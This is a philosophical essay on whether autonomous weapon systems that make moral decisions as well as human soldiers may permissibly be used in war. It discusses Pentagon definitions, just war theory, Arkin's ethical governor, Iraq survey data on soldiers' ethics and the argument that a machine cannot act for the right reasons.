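# Whether autonomous weapons that decide as well as humans may be used in war

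## The weapons, the rules of war and the assumption of equal decisions

Autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which the press usually calls killer robots, are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch proposed a pre-emptive ban on them in 2012, and philosophers, lawyers and governments have argued ever since over whether armies may use them. Much of the argument is about competence, since a machine might mistake a farmer for a fighter or shoot a man who is trying to surrender. Engineers may one day fix such faults and build a weapon that makes moral decisions as well as a human soldier does, or better. Using it in war might then be permissible, meaning not wrong once one has weighed every reason for and against, or some other objection might still make it wrong.

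Three philosophers, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, argued in 2015 that there would be something wrong with using autonomous weapons even if they decided as well as humans, because a machine cannot act for the right reasons when it decides who dies. Their critics dispute nearly every step of this argument. To judge between them, it helps to establish first what the weapons are, what the rules of war require of anyone who fights, and exactly what we assume when we say that a machine decides as well as a person.

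### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapon systems (AWS) for use in international talks (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and philosophers often use the American one. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an AWS as a weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has already selected.

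The Department treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a particular model of tank. A missile that an operator sends after one formation is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. A weapon with orders to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley is autonomous, because the human has chosen only a description and the machine finds the targets that fit it.

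The definition does not depend on what the weapon looks like. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that it should therefore cover the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. If they are right, the machine that decides who dies may be a program controlling a thousand drones, and the robot infantryman of the philosophical examples is a simplification. Classification also depends on how a weapon is intended to be used. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), some weapons in service can already run fully autonomously but are operated as semi-autonomous ones solely because of doctrine and policy. An order could move such a weapon from the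 semi-autonomous class to the autonomous one overnight.

The 2023 directive does not forbid weapons that select human targets. The Department requires designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each attack. Three senior officials must approve a new AWS before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The main exemptions are for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against materiel, so a weapon that selects people must go through the full review. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision might shorten testing or reduce human judgement. The deadline passed in early September,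 but at the start of October the latest publicly traceable version was still that of January 2023.

Another vocabulary describes weapons by where the human stands in the "loop", the chain of steps that ends in an attack. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021) distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, an operator must perform at least one necessary step, such as releasing the bomb. With a human on the loop, the system can carry out every step alone, but a supervisor holds a veto. With the human out of the loop, there is no supervisor. The Department's definition covers the last two arrangements. Dombrovszki reserves the term AWS for weapons with the human out of the loop, and in 2021 he described them as still to come. That is now doubtful, because CSIS reports that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, though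 it also reports in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. The Department's wider definition seems better for the moral question, because a supervisor who does not use the veto has still left the choice of target to the machine.

### Strong autonomy, and how little intelligence it takes

A weapon can select a target without help and still not make the kind of choice that worries philosophers. The Harpy, a loitering munition, circles over a limited area and searches for enemy radars. Nobody tells it which radar to hit, so it meets the directive's definition. But its designers fixed in advance what sort of target it would attack, and anyone who knew where the radars were could predict the result fairly well.

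A strongly autonomous weapon system is an AWS that makes its own choice of whom to attack, meaning that no operator or programmer made or could foresee that particular choice. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have roughly this kind of weapon in mind. They allow that even the people who built the machine might not understand its final decisions. They say they mean something beyond the weapons of their day. Their nearest existing example is the Phalanx, a close-in defensive gun on American and British warships that has an autonomous mode.

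The philosophers have in mind a weapon that makes good decisions within a narrow domain and can do nothing else. It could not play chess, diagnose an illness or pass for a human in conversation. Dombrovszki also distinguishes general AI from what he calls modular AI, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and adds that armies would consider general intelligence a drawback in a weapon. A machine this narrow might not decide well, however. A soldier uses a great deal of ordinary knowledge about people to tell whether a limping man with a rifle is surrendering or moving to a better position, and it is not clear how much of that knowledge a specialist system could do without. The philosophers assume for the sake of argument that such a system can decide well.

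Others think it is a mistake to speak of a machine's own choice. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, holds that the machines of the near future are not morally autonomous in any sense. On its account, they take their goals from us, and they can malfunction or make mistakes but cannot commit war crimes. It defines moral autonomy as the capacity to choose the principles and goals one lives by. Strong autonomy requires much less. A weapon could take all its goals from its commander and still reach a verdict about a particular person that no human had reached or could have predicted. The 2015 argument requires only strong autonomy, and it relies on the machine lacking moral autonomy.

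### The rules for going to war and for fighting in it

Most of this debate takes its terms from just war theory, which separates the decision to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from conduct within it (*jus in bello*). Under *jus ad bellum*, a state needs a just cause. Self-defence is the standard one, and preventing genocide may be another. The state must also aim to restore peace and act with the right intention, though some dispute the requirement of right intention. The principles of *jus in bello* underlie international humanitarian law.

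Distinction, which some writers call discrimination, requires fighters to direct their attacks only at combatants, never at civilians. It also protects soldiers who are *hors de combat*, meaning that they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to go on fighting. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Uniforms make the principle easy to apply in clear cases, which are rare in guerrilla wars.

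Proportionality concerns the civilians whom an attack will harm even though nobody aims at them. The expected harm to them must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker expects. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Dombrovszki folds it into proportionality, but the two can come apart. If a patrol can take a lone sentry prisoner at no risk and with no loss to its mission, shooting him endangers no civilian, so proportionality is silent, and yet the killing serves no purpose that a capture would not have served as well. (How far the law itself, as opposed to morality, obliges soldiers to capture when they can is a matter of dispute.)

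The traditional view is that soldiers who take up arms become a threat to the other side and so lose their ordinary right not to be attacked. This applies to both armies, whichever has the just cause, and is called the moral equality of combatants. Revisionists object that people who defend their country against invaders have done nothing to forfeit their rights, and that only those who fight on the unjust side are liable to attack. This dispute matters less for the debate about autonomous weapons than the fact that both views base the permission to kill on the person attacked, either on the threat he poses or on the wrong he is doing. Neither view depends on the nature of the attacker, so if a rifleman may kill a particular enemy, some further argument is needed to show why a machine may not. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*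 that critics of autonomous weapons have had difficulty providing one.

### What kind of objection, and to what kind of mistake

A pro tanto reason always counts, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a promise to meet a friend gives you a pro tanto reason to go. If you break the promise to pull a stranger out of a river, you act rightly, but you still owe your friend an explanation because the promise still counts. A verdict that an act is impermissible, by contrast, is a conclusion about the balance of all such reasons.

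Readers of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser sometimes confuse a strong reason against autonomous weapons with an absolute prohibition. The abstract of *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to them, gives their conclusion as that the use of strongly autonomous weapons is morally impermissible even if the machines decide just as well as humans. But in their notes, the three disclaim an absolute prohibition. They assert a strong pro tanto reason against letting AWS make life-or-death decisions, and they accept that it could be outweighed, for instance if the machines were significantly better than soldiers. To refute them, a critic would therefore have to show that this reason has no force, or too little to matter, and not just that AWS would sometimes be permissible.

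Objections to AWS can also be contingent or non-contingent. A contingent objection would lapse if the machines became good enough, while a non-contingent one would hold even against a perfect machine. Human Rights Watch's complaint that AWS will lack the sensing and understanding to tell civilians from fighters is contingent on its face, since better sensors and software would answer it. A non-contingent objection need not be decisive, because it can always apply and still be weak. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser admit that in one limited sense every objection to AWS may be contingent, since perhaps none justifies a ban in all circumstances. They call their own objection non-contingent because it remains however well the machines perform, even where other reasons outweigh it.

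Performing well means avoiding three kinds of mistake. An empirical mistake is about the facts, as when a soldier takes a surveyor's tripod for a rocket launcher. In a practical mistake, the agent knows the facts and judges rightly what to do but fails to carry it out. For example, a warning shot might go low and kill someone. In a moral mistake, the agent has the facts right but misjudges what ought to be done, as when an officer correctly expects an air strike to kill thirty villagers and thinks that destroying one parked lorry justifies their deaths.

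The Department of Defense has well-developed terms for the first two. In the directive, a "failure" includes malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and human error, and an "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The directive covers moral mistakes only indirectly, through its references to the law of war and the commander's intent. A strike on exactly what the commander meant to attack is not an unintended engagement, even if the commander was wrong to want it attacked.

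### The same verdicts, or the same number of victims

The equality assumption, made for argument's sake, is that an autonomous weapon system makes moral decisions as good as those of human soldiers. "As good as" has more than one meaning, and the choice of meaning affects who dies.

Suppose a human patrol guards the road into a town. Over some months, 1,000 people approach the patrol, which must judge whether each one is an attacker, and it wrongly kills five. A machine judges the same 1,000 people and also wrongly kills five. Suppose too that both stop the same number of real attackers, since otherwise a machine that never fired would count as flawless.

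On one reading of equality, the machine makes the same decision as the patrol in every case, so the same five people on that road die whether the soldiers or the machine decides.

The other reading requires only the same error rate, five in 1,000. If *k* is the number of people whom both the patrol and the machine would wrongly kill, replacing the patrol saves 5 − *k* people and kills 5 − *k* others, or four of each if *k* = 1. If the two sets of mistakes were independent, the expected value of *k* would be 5 × 5/1,000, or 0.025, so the machine's five victims would almost always be different people from the patrol's. The true overlap would probably be larger, because some cases, such as a man running at dusk with a bundle under his coat, are hard for soldiers and machines alike. Still, soldiers and machines tend to err from different causes. An article from NDU Press (2020), the publishing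 house of the US National Defense University, reports the roboticist Ronald Arkin's point that machines are free of fear, anger and the wish for revenge, but adds that they still make mistakes.

Equal totals can also hide unequal risks. Say that the patrol errs when it is tired, so that each of the 1,000 runs about the same risk of a wrongful death, one in 200. Say that the machine errs over long objects on people's shoulders, and that all five of its victims are among twenty farmers with irrigation pipes. Their risk is one in four and everyone else's is nil. The farmers have a complaint that the rate of error does not register. (Human patrols concentrate their mistakes as well, and often on worse grounds than pipes.)

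In this case, the assumption of equal decisions removes one of the usual objections, that the machine may misidentify people. It misjudges no more people than the patrol does, so misjudgement gives no reason to prefer the patrol. The five deaths are still wrongful, but anyone who finds five in 1,000 intolerable should withdraw the soldiers too. The pipe carriers show that if equal decisions means only equal error rates, a concern about fairness can remain after the concern about accuracy has been answered.

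Malfunction is a less simple objection. If a jammed sensor or a software fault caused some of the machine's five killings, they are already in the count. But a machine that judged 199,000 people without error and then, on the night an enemy hacked it, killed the next 1,000 would also have a rate of five in 1,000. The assumption removes this objection only if it covers the spread of errors as well as their average. Dombrovszki considers malfunction, hacking and theft together, and thinks they pose little danger to civilians because AWS would operate only in militarised zones. Neither a road into a town nor the war in Ukraine fits that description well. CSIS counted some 5,300 Shahed-type drones in Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025.

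Other objections still apply even if machines decide as well as humans. One, about *jus ad bellum*, is that if machines spare an army casualties, its government may go to war more readily, and unjust wars may become more common. This concern does not depend on how the machine judges the people on the road. Dombrovszki, following earlier work by Strawser, replies that gunpowder, steam and nuclear weapons also gave one side a sudden advantage, so the objection applies to every new military technology. The objection is therefore not specific to AWS, but it may still have weight. The right-reasons argument also still applies, since it concerns why the machine fires and not whom it fires at. So does the worry about a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing, because one may still ask who is responsible for the five deaths. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots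 and Respect*, concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted, but defends the intuition that something about it is ethically problematic.

Objections of this sort are best tested on the same-verdict reading, because the machine and the human would then kill the same people. For decisions about actual deployment, the rate reading is the relevant one, and an army's own tests will mostly measure rates. On either reading, a machine that only equals humans doesn't reduce wrongful deaths, so it has no such benefit to weigh against an objection to its use. It may spare the soldiers it replaces, which counts for a good deal, but a moderately strong pro tanto reason against using it could still outweigh that. If the machine wrongly killed two people where a patrol would wrongly kill five, the same reason would also have to outweigh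 the three lives saved.

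## Arkin's robot soldier: the argument that good enough decisions suffice

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin described a robot soldier that would check every attack against the laws of war before it fired. He argued that it need only behave better than human troops, not be morally perfect. He thinks this is a low bar, because human troops often behave badly. If he is right, engineers may well be able to build machines that behave as well as soldiers, and then better, and the case for using them would seem hard to reject.

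### How the ethical governor works

The central component of Arkin's design is the ethical governor, which stands between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. According to Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay that defends Arkin's main idea while calling parts of his architecture dated, it works roughly as follows. Before a mission, people load it with the relevant parts of the law of armed conflict and with the rules of engagement, which are an army's orders about when its troops may use force. They can add the coordinates of hospitals, schools and monuments. Once the robot has found a possible target, the governor compares the proposed attack with every constraint on its list, and it keeps the trigger locked unless the attack satisfies all of them. If the robot cannot tell what the target is, or whether a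 rule applies, it does not fire. A human operator can override the lock, though the machine will remind him that he may be about to commit a war crime. (The essay calls this component the "Ethical Adaptor". In Arkin's own design that name belongs to another part, which restricts the robot's use of weapons after something has gone wrong.)

An attack has to pass every test, so each further constraint can only make the robot fire less often. But some constraints are much easier to check than others. The governor can use arithmetic to check whether a building lies inside a forbidden set of coordinates. Before it can check whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, somebody has to turn "excessive" into a quantity it can compute.

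The essay's best example involves an easy constraint. In October 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to the essay, a drone of Arkin's type with the same task would not have fired at the hospital unless a human overrode it. This seems right if the drone had the hospital's correct coordinates or its sensors had detected a protective emblem on the roof. If its list of protected sites had been out of date and no emblem had been visible, the governor would not have blocked the attack.

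Arkin's robot differs most clearly from a frightened young soldier in holding fire when in doubt. A soldier who waits to be sure may die, so he may reasonably shoot on weaker evidence than a robot would need. If a robot waits too long and nobody else is in danger, its owners lose only money. But if it is guarding a platoon or a village, its caution can get people killed, and a fair comparison with human guards has to count those deaths. The designers also choose this default, and as the essay admits, another army could build the same machine and have it fire when in doubt.

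### The survey behind the low bar

Arkin bases his view of human troops mainly on a survey from the Iraq war. The commanding general there asked for it, and the Office of the US Army Surgeon General sent a team that worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). The team came mainly to study the mental health of soldiers and Marines and the care available to them. It was also the first such team to ask about battlefield ethics, so that the services could improve their training. It chose units that had seen a great deal of combat, collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, and reported the results in *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006).

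The Pentagon released the findings in May 2007. The table combines the list in the Sun Journal with Morgan's (2007) figures on reporting a comrade, from *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse*.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent Iraqi | 55% | 40% |
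| Had mistreated civilians or damaged property unnecessarily | about 10% | about 10% |

According to JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007), fewer than half in either service said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour in general, as opposed to killing or injuring. A Pentagon subcommittee later looked into the reluctance to report and suggested, in findings that Time quoted, that it might come from loyalty to the unit, fear for one's career, ignorance, or a feeling that the act was justified.

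Morgan reported that troops who were very angry, or who had been through heavy combat, were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. This finding considerably strengthens Arkin's argument. If anger is a cause of the mistreatment and not just correlated with it, a machine without anger lacks one of the causes.

The survey is much weaker as a measure of what a robot has to beat. It mostly recorded attitudes. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reported that Gale Pollock, then the Army's acting surgeon general, maintained that troops were not acting on such views, although one respondent in ten had admitted to some mistreatment. That figure, about 177 people, counts people rather than decisions. Mistreatment included kicking or hitting a civilian, and the same question covered needless damage to property. If each respondent had dealt with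 1,000 civilians and each of the 177 had mistreated one of them, the rate would be one in 10,000 encounters. If each of the 177 had done so ten times, it would be one in 1,000. The published percentages fit either rate, and neither is a rate of wrongful killing, which is what a comparison between a patrol and a machine would require.

The survey figures above show that many troops in hard-fighting units held views at odds with the rules they were meant to follow, and that a good number would keep quiet about a comrade who broke them. Official records therefore probably understate how often soldiers kill wrongly. But the figures do not establish that the number of admitted and observed war crimes is "staggering", as Dakota Digital Academy calls it. The true human baseline could be well above or well below what Arkin supposes. The sample adds to the uncertainty, because the survey team sought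 out the units with the most combat instead of sampling the force at random. Even a random sample of 447 Marines would leave a margin of error of about four and a half points either way on the 40 per cent figure.

### From performance to permission, and from permission to duty

None of this affects the structure of Arkin's argument, which depends only on the claim that machines could perform as well as soldiers, however well soldiers actually perform. The argument can be stated in four lines.

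1. In a just war, an army may send human soldiers to fight, even though they will sometimes kill people wrongly.
2. Whether it may send one kind of fighter in place of another depends on how well each keeps to *jus in bello*.
3. Some AWS would keep to *jus in bello* at least as well as human soldiers.
4. So in a just war an army may send those AWS.

The right-reasons argument is an objection to the second line, which is a moral claim, and not to the third, which is an empirical prediction. According to that argument, two fighters with identical records can have different motives for killing.

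An army may be permitted to use a weapon without having a duty to use it. In a 2010 paper about remotely piloted drones, Bradley Strawser argued that permission can become a duty. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not, other things being equal, choose a means that exposes that person to potentially lethal risk, unless taking the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means would. So if a drone can do the work of a crewed aircraft in a just action without a significant loss of capability, the air force ought to send the drone. Applied to autonomous weapons, the same reasoning implies a duty to replace infantrymen with robots.

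Strawser did not accept that result in 2010, because he thought that principled objections to AWS were strong enough to override the principle. Five years later he and his co-authors called the arguments for such a duty compelling, while still objecting to the weapons. These positions can be consistent, because the duty is only pro tanto and can be outweighed. The principle also requires that the safer means not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse, a condition its users sometimes overlook. Somebody who thinks it is unjust to let a machine choose whom to kill can therefore accept the principle in full and deny that it ever applies to AWS. The principle cannot refute that objection, but it can settle cases where no such objection succeeds. In those cases it seems merely to reflect what any decent commander already believes about his own troops.

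Erich Riesen, a philosopher then finishing his doctorate, saw a further limit to the principle. It gives hardly any reason to prefer an autonomous weapon to a drone, because a drone pilot in Nevada is already about as safe from the enemy as anyone can be. In his essay on the Blog of the APA, Riesen therefore extends the principle to moral risk, which is the risk of becoming blameworthy, and to psychological risk, which includes the depression, guilt and post-traumatic stress that drone crews also suffer. He asks only that the machine keep to the laws of war as well as systems with a human in the loop, such as drones, do on average. His argument therefore requires only the equality assumption, whereas Arkin wants the machine to do better.

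Riesen supports the part about moral risk with a hypothetical case. A wanted terrorist is in a house with two other important targets and three civilians. Either a commander decides alone whether to bomb it, or a panel of eleven (four ethicists, three civilians and four commanders) decides by blind vote, and the two methods are equally likely to give the right answer. Riesen prefers the panel because it spreads the blame if the strike turns out to be wrong. He thinks that with blame, as with pain, it is better for a hundred people to bear one unit each than for one person to bear a hundred. If the badness of blame rose with its square, for example, eleven units would count as 121 when the commander bore them all, but as 11 when the panellists bore one each. He thinks AWS spread blame in a similar way, because when one of them kills wrongly, designers, testers and regulators share the blame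 that would otherwise fall on a young soldier.

This assumes that blame divides, which it may not. If three people push a man off a bridge, we don't usually think each is a third as guilty as a lone pusher would have been. If all eleven panellists voted for a strike that they should have seen was wrong, each might bear most of the blame that the commander would have borne, and the total blame would be greater. Riesen's analogy is more convincing for feelings of guilt, because people probably do find shared guilt easier to live with, though he says this is an empirical hunch.

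Michael Robillard and Strawser argued in 2014 that a society exploits its soldiers if it makes them face hard moral choices without equipping them to do so. In the 2015 paper, Strawser and his co-authors warn against concluding from this that armies should use fighters without moral feelings. They think the 2014 argument gives society a heavier duty to recruit people who can bear such choices. If society can recruit such people at reasonable cost, it has another way to relieve soldiers of moral burdens, so the moral risk is not strictly unnecessary and Riesen's extension is somewhat weaker.

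Riesen's other argument is that robots can reduce harm to the people they face. A robot can approach, wait, or try a non-lethal weapon where a soldier would have to shoot, because losing a robot is not a moral loss. He cites the engineer John Canning's idea of a machine that would aim at weapons instead of the people holding them, so that a civilian with a gun for his own protection would lose only the gun. Riesen concedes that the argument applies equally to remotely controlled robots, so it supports keeping soldiers out of danger but does not by itself justify removing human judgement from the decision. He concludes only that armies should keep developing the technology, and that anyone who wants a ban must give reasons that outweigh these benefits.

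### Whether rules can replace moral judgement

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser doubt that a machine could decide as well as a good soldier. Their first argument in the 2015 paper is that moral judgement is not codifiable, meaning that nobody could write a list of rules that an agent without moral judgement could apply mechanically and always get the right answer. Computers, they add, can only apply rules of that kind. They conclude that a computer may see further and shoot straighter than a person, and so make fewer empirical and practical mistakes, but will make moral mistakes wherever a situation calls for judgement.

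The rule against shooting a man who has raised his hands needs an exception, because he may be signalling to a mortar crew. That exception needs its own exception, because he may be telling the crew to stop firing. It is hard to believe that even a very patient lawyer could list every exception.

Philosophers who agree on little else support this view of morality. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought human affairs were too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. In Kant's theory, a person has to use judgement to formulate the principle behind a proposed act before testing whether everyone could adopt it. W. D. Ross held that when duties conflict we can only study the situation and form a considered opinion about which is weightier. Some writers, notably Jonathan Dancy, go further and doubt that morality rests on general principles at all, but the argument against machines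 does not depend on this stronger view.

The fact that no list of rules gets every case right does not show that a machine with a good list would do worse than soldiers, who also get some cases wrong. Suppose that handling four of the 1,000 people on the road correctly takes judgement, and that the machine mishandles those four and nobody else. A patrol that has judgement, but loses it when tired or angry and mishandles five people, still does worse. The argument rules out a perfect rule-following machine. To rule out one that does as well as soldiers, Purves and his colleagues would have to show that the cases which defeat the rules are more common than the cases in which soldiers fail to use their judgement. Reflection on the nature of morality cannot establish how common either kind of case is.

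Many computer scientists would object to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that machines only apply rules that somebody has written. Engineers give a learned system many examples, often with the answers they want. A training procedure then adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the system's answers come close to those, so the system can learn to recognize surrender without anybody writing down what it looks like. Dakota Digital Academy describes work on weapons that would learn habits of moral response this way, much as children do, and use them to supplement Arkin's explicit rules.

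Bellaby (2021) argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that a machine stays bound by its programming and is not a full agent, however many layers of learned behaviour lie between the programmer and the decision. He is right that a learned system follows instructions, but those instructions specify how to multiply and add numbers and contain nothing about surrender, civilians or excessive harm. The thesis that morality is uncodifiable concerns moral rules, such as "spare anyone who has surrendered", and a system can execute arithmetic flawlessly without containing any such rule. Similarly, human neurons presumably obey the laws of chemistry, but it does not follow that people apply a moral code mechanically. Bellaby's point bears more on who is responsible for the machine's acts than on how good its decisions can be.

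Riesen also rejects the picture of AI as a list of rules, but he relies more on another reply. He thinks AWS extend human decisions and are not agents that have to judge anything. In his view, testing can establish whether they reliably carry out judgements that people have made ahead of time about what counts as surrender or how much collateral damage is acceptable. But people can describe future situations only in general terms, so judgements made ahead of time are very close to what the critics call a code, and Riesen seems not to notice this concession. His reply works best if people convey those judgements through examples and a learned system generalises from them.

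David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has changed his mind about autonomous weapons. A commission he chaired in 2014 concluded that nobody could program them to comply with the Geneva Conventions in ground operations. In *Drone warfare with a moral code* (Engelsberg Ideas, June 2026), he wrote that recent advances in AI should make it possible to train such a weapon to act ethically. He regards an officer's questions before a strike (how sure am I of the target, how many civilians may die, could I wait?) as trade-offs between values. Commanders would set how much weight each value gets, and the machine would log those weights so that anyone could inspect and challenge its reasoning afterwards. He does not claim that the machine would be a moral agent.

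His proposal tries to combine the abilities of learned systems with transparency, which is hard to do. The advances that changed his mind came from systems whose weights were learned, so no commander chose them and no auditor can simply read them. The transparency he promises comes from a short list of explicit weights, but that list is a code again, and open to the old objection that no fixed weighting suits every case. Arkin saw this difficulty in 2009 and decided against learning. He objected that a neural network cannot reconstruct a justification for its choice, and that its operator cannot reliably predict what it will do. Dakota Digital Academy answers that people are unpredictable too, and that they often make up their justifications after the event.

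That answer seems fair as far as moral standing goes, but an army has less evidence about how a machine will behave than about how a soldier will. It knows from long experience how people behave under fire. It has no comparable experience with a new network, and it can't tell from the network's successes in training where the network will fail. So the uncodifiability argument doesn't show that machines can't decide as well as humans, but the reply to it makes it harder to verify that they do.

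### What agreement on paper would show

The obvious way to compare a machine's moral judgement with a soldier's is to give both the same written cases. If a language model and a group of experienced officers each read 1,000 short descriptions of people approaching a checkpoint, and the model agreed with the officers' majority verdict on 980 of them, that would count against the view that machines cannot form sensible verdicts at all. But the 20 disagreements would be four times the patrol's five wrongful killings. The model might be right and the officers wrong in some of those 20 cases, but we cannot tell how many from the agreement score.

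Whoever writes a description such as "a man limps towards you, holding his rifle by the barrel" has already done part of the judging, by noticing the limp and the grip and deciding that they matter. At the checkpoint, the soldier or the machine has to pick out what matters from the dust and shouting, which is a large part of what the defenders of moral judgement mean by the term.

Sparks raises a more basic doubt in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, arguing that a system that has learned to predict people's moral verdicts is not making moral judgements, because it cannot consider whether its aims are right to pursue. Such a system may also preserve the opinions that imperfect people held at a particular time. Only the second worry matters for the equality assumption, which is about the quality of the verdicts and not how the system reaches them. If a model learned from soldiers who think that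 noncombatants deserve no respect, and agreed with them perfectly, it would reproduce their faults.

Sparks adds that in a narrow enough domain, one can define "good" without any moral judgement, as a good chess move is one that makes winning more likely. This helps the defenders of AWS, since some kinds of fighting may be narrow enough, though guarding a checkpoint outside a crowded town surely isn't.

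A machine's verdicts on paper may also differ from what it does in the field. The Iraq survey has the same weakness, since 55 per cent of soldiers said they would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent person, but the survey didn't test whether they would. Field trials are better evidence, but serious mistakes are rare, so many trials are needed. A weapon that wrongly killed five people in 1,000 would have about an 8 per cent chance of getting through 500 independent trials without a mistake. It takes about 600 flawless trials to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and even then the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

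### Reliable for which task, and who has to show it

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single degree of reliability, because reliability depends on conditions. A rifle that hardly ever jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest source of radio waves in its search area and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a commander fires it where both are present and it destroys the civilian one, the missile has behaved as anyone who understood it would have predicted, and the commander is at fault. The article concludes that we should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user. We should then compare people who use AWS with people who use ordinary weapons, since even a robot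 rifleman would need a crew to maintain, arm and transport it.

Whether a machine does better than the average soldier can depend on where its commander sends it. Suppose that on an open road a machine wrongly kills one in every 1,000 people it meets and a patrol wrongly kills five, while in a crowded market the machine wrongly kills 20 and the patrol eight. If a tenth of the people they meet are in the market, the machine's overall rate is 2.9 in 1,000 and the patrol's is 5.3. If half are, the same machine's rate is 10.5 and the patrol's is 6.5. The two rates are equal when a quarter are in the market. The commander would keep wrongful killings lowest by sending the machine to the road and the patrol to the market, which gives a rate of 1.7 in 1,000 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. Arkin's standard therefore makes more sense as a test for each kind of mission than as a general approval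 of a weapon.

Since the evidence is incomplete, much depends on who must produce it. Zając (2024) divides the burden of proof in two. Those who want to permit AWS must show that the weapons can comply with the law of armed conflict. This burden is heavy for a particular model, and they can meet it only by testing the model realistically in the conditions where it is meant to be used. Zając, who opposes a ban, suspects that many designs will fail such tests, especially those built with machine learning, and that perhaps all designs will fail for a time.

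A single counterexample, however, is enough to refute the claim that no AWS could ever comply. Zając's is an uncrewed fighter that attacks enemy aircraft in a zone closed to civilian traffic. Everyone in an enemy aircraft there is a combatant, and the crew can surrender only by bailing out. The example seems sound. It also shows the limits of the argument from uncodifiability, because a pilot in that airspace may need only a short list of rules. But it does not show that a machine could manage a checkpoint.

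Zając argues that those who want a ban must justify any objection that does not rest on the law of armed conflict. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, he says, and Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea would take a serious risk by giving up a powerful weapon. He concludes that such an objection must rest on values that everyone recognises, and that critics must be willing to apply the same objection to other weapons.

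Zając's test is a reasonable standard for a worldwide ban, but it is too strict for deciding whether there is anything wrong with using AWS, since hardly any claim in moral philosophy is universally accepted. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim only a strong pro tanto reason against using AWS, so their argument could fail the test and still be right.

Requiring proof that a particular weapon decides well enough has a practical weakness, because states review their own weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges them to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, but few have certified that they regularly carry out these reviews. Dakota Digital Academy proposes to build on Article 36 with detailed standards and realistic demonstrations, and would set a much higher standard for an autonomous sentry at a checkpoint than for a missile that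 only has to tell tanks from cars. But the state that wants the weapon would still certify it. Zając expects that if early designs fail, arms makers and interested armies will press for easier tests.

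## The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier: the demand for right reasons

Arkin would let an army choose between soldiers and machines solely by how well each behaves. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think this leaves something out. They describe two soldiers who follow the rules of war, and expect us to feel that there would still be something wrong with sending either to fight. If that feeling is right, good conduct is not enough to make a fighter acceptable, and a machine that behaves as well as a soldier might be unacceptable too.

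### Two soldiers who keep the rules

The Racist Soldier fights for a country with a just cause, such as self-defence, but he does so out of racist hatred of the enemy. He kills scores of their soldiers, all of them legitimate targets, and stays within *jus in bello* throughout. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, contrasts him with a man who would kill from a sense of duty and regret having to. Purves and colleagues think it would be wrong to deploy the Racist Soldier, and that the likely explanation is that "he is acting for the wrong reasons".

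The Sociopathic Soldier also has a just cause, because an aggressive neighbour has invaded his country. He gets no pleasure from hurting people, but he does not treat the harm an act would cause as a reason against doing it. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers without recognising that their suffering is bad. His indifference makes him good at the job, and he observes distinction and proportionality, though not for moral reasons.

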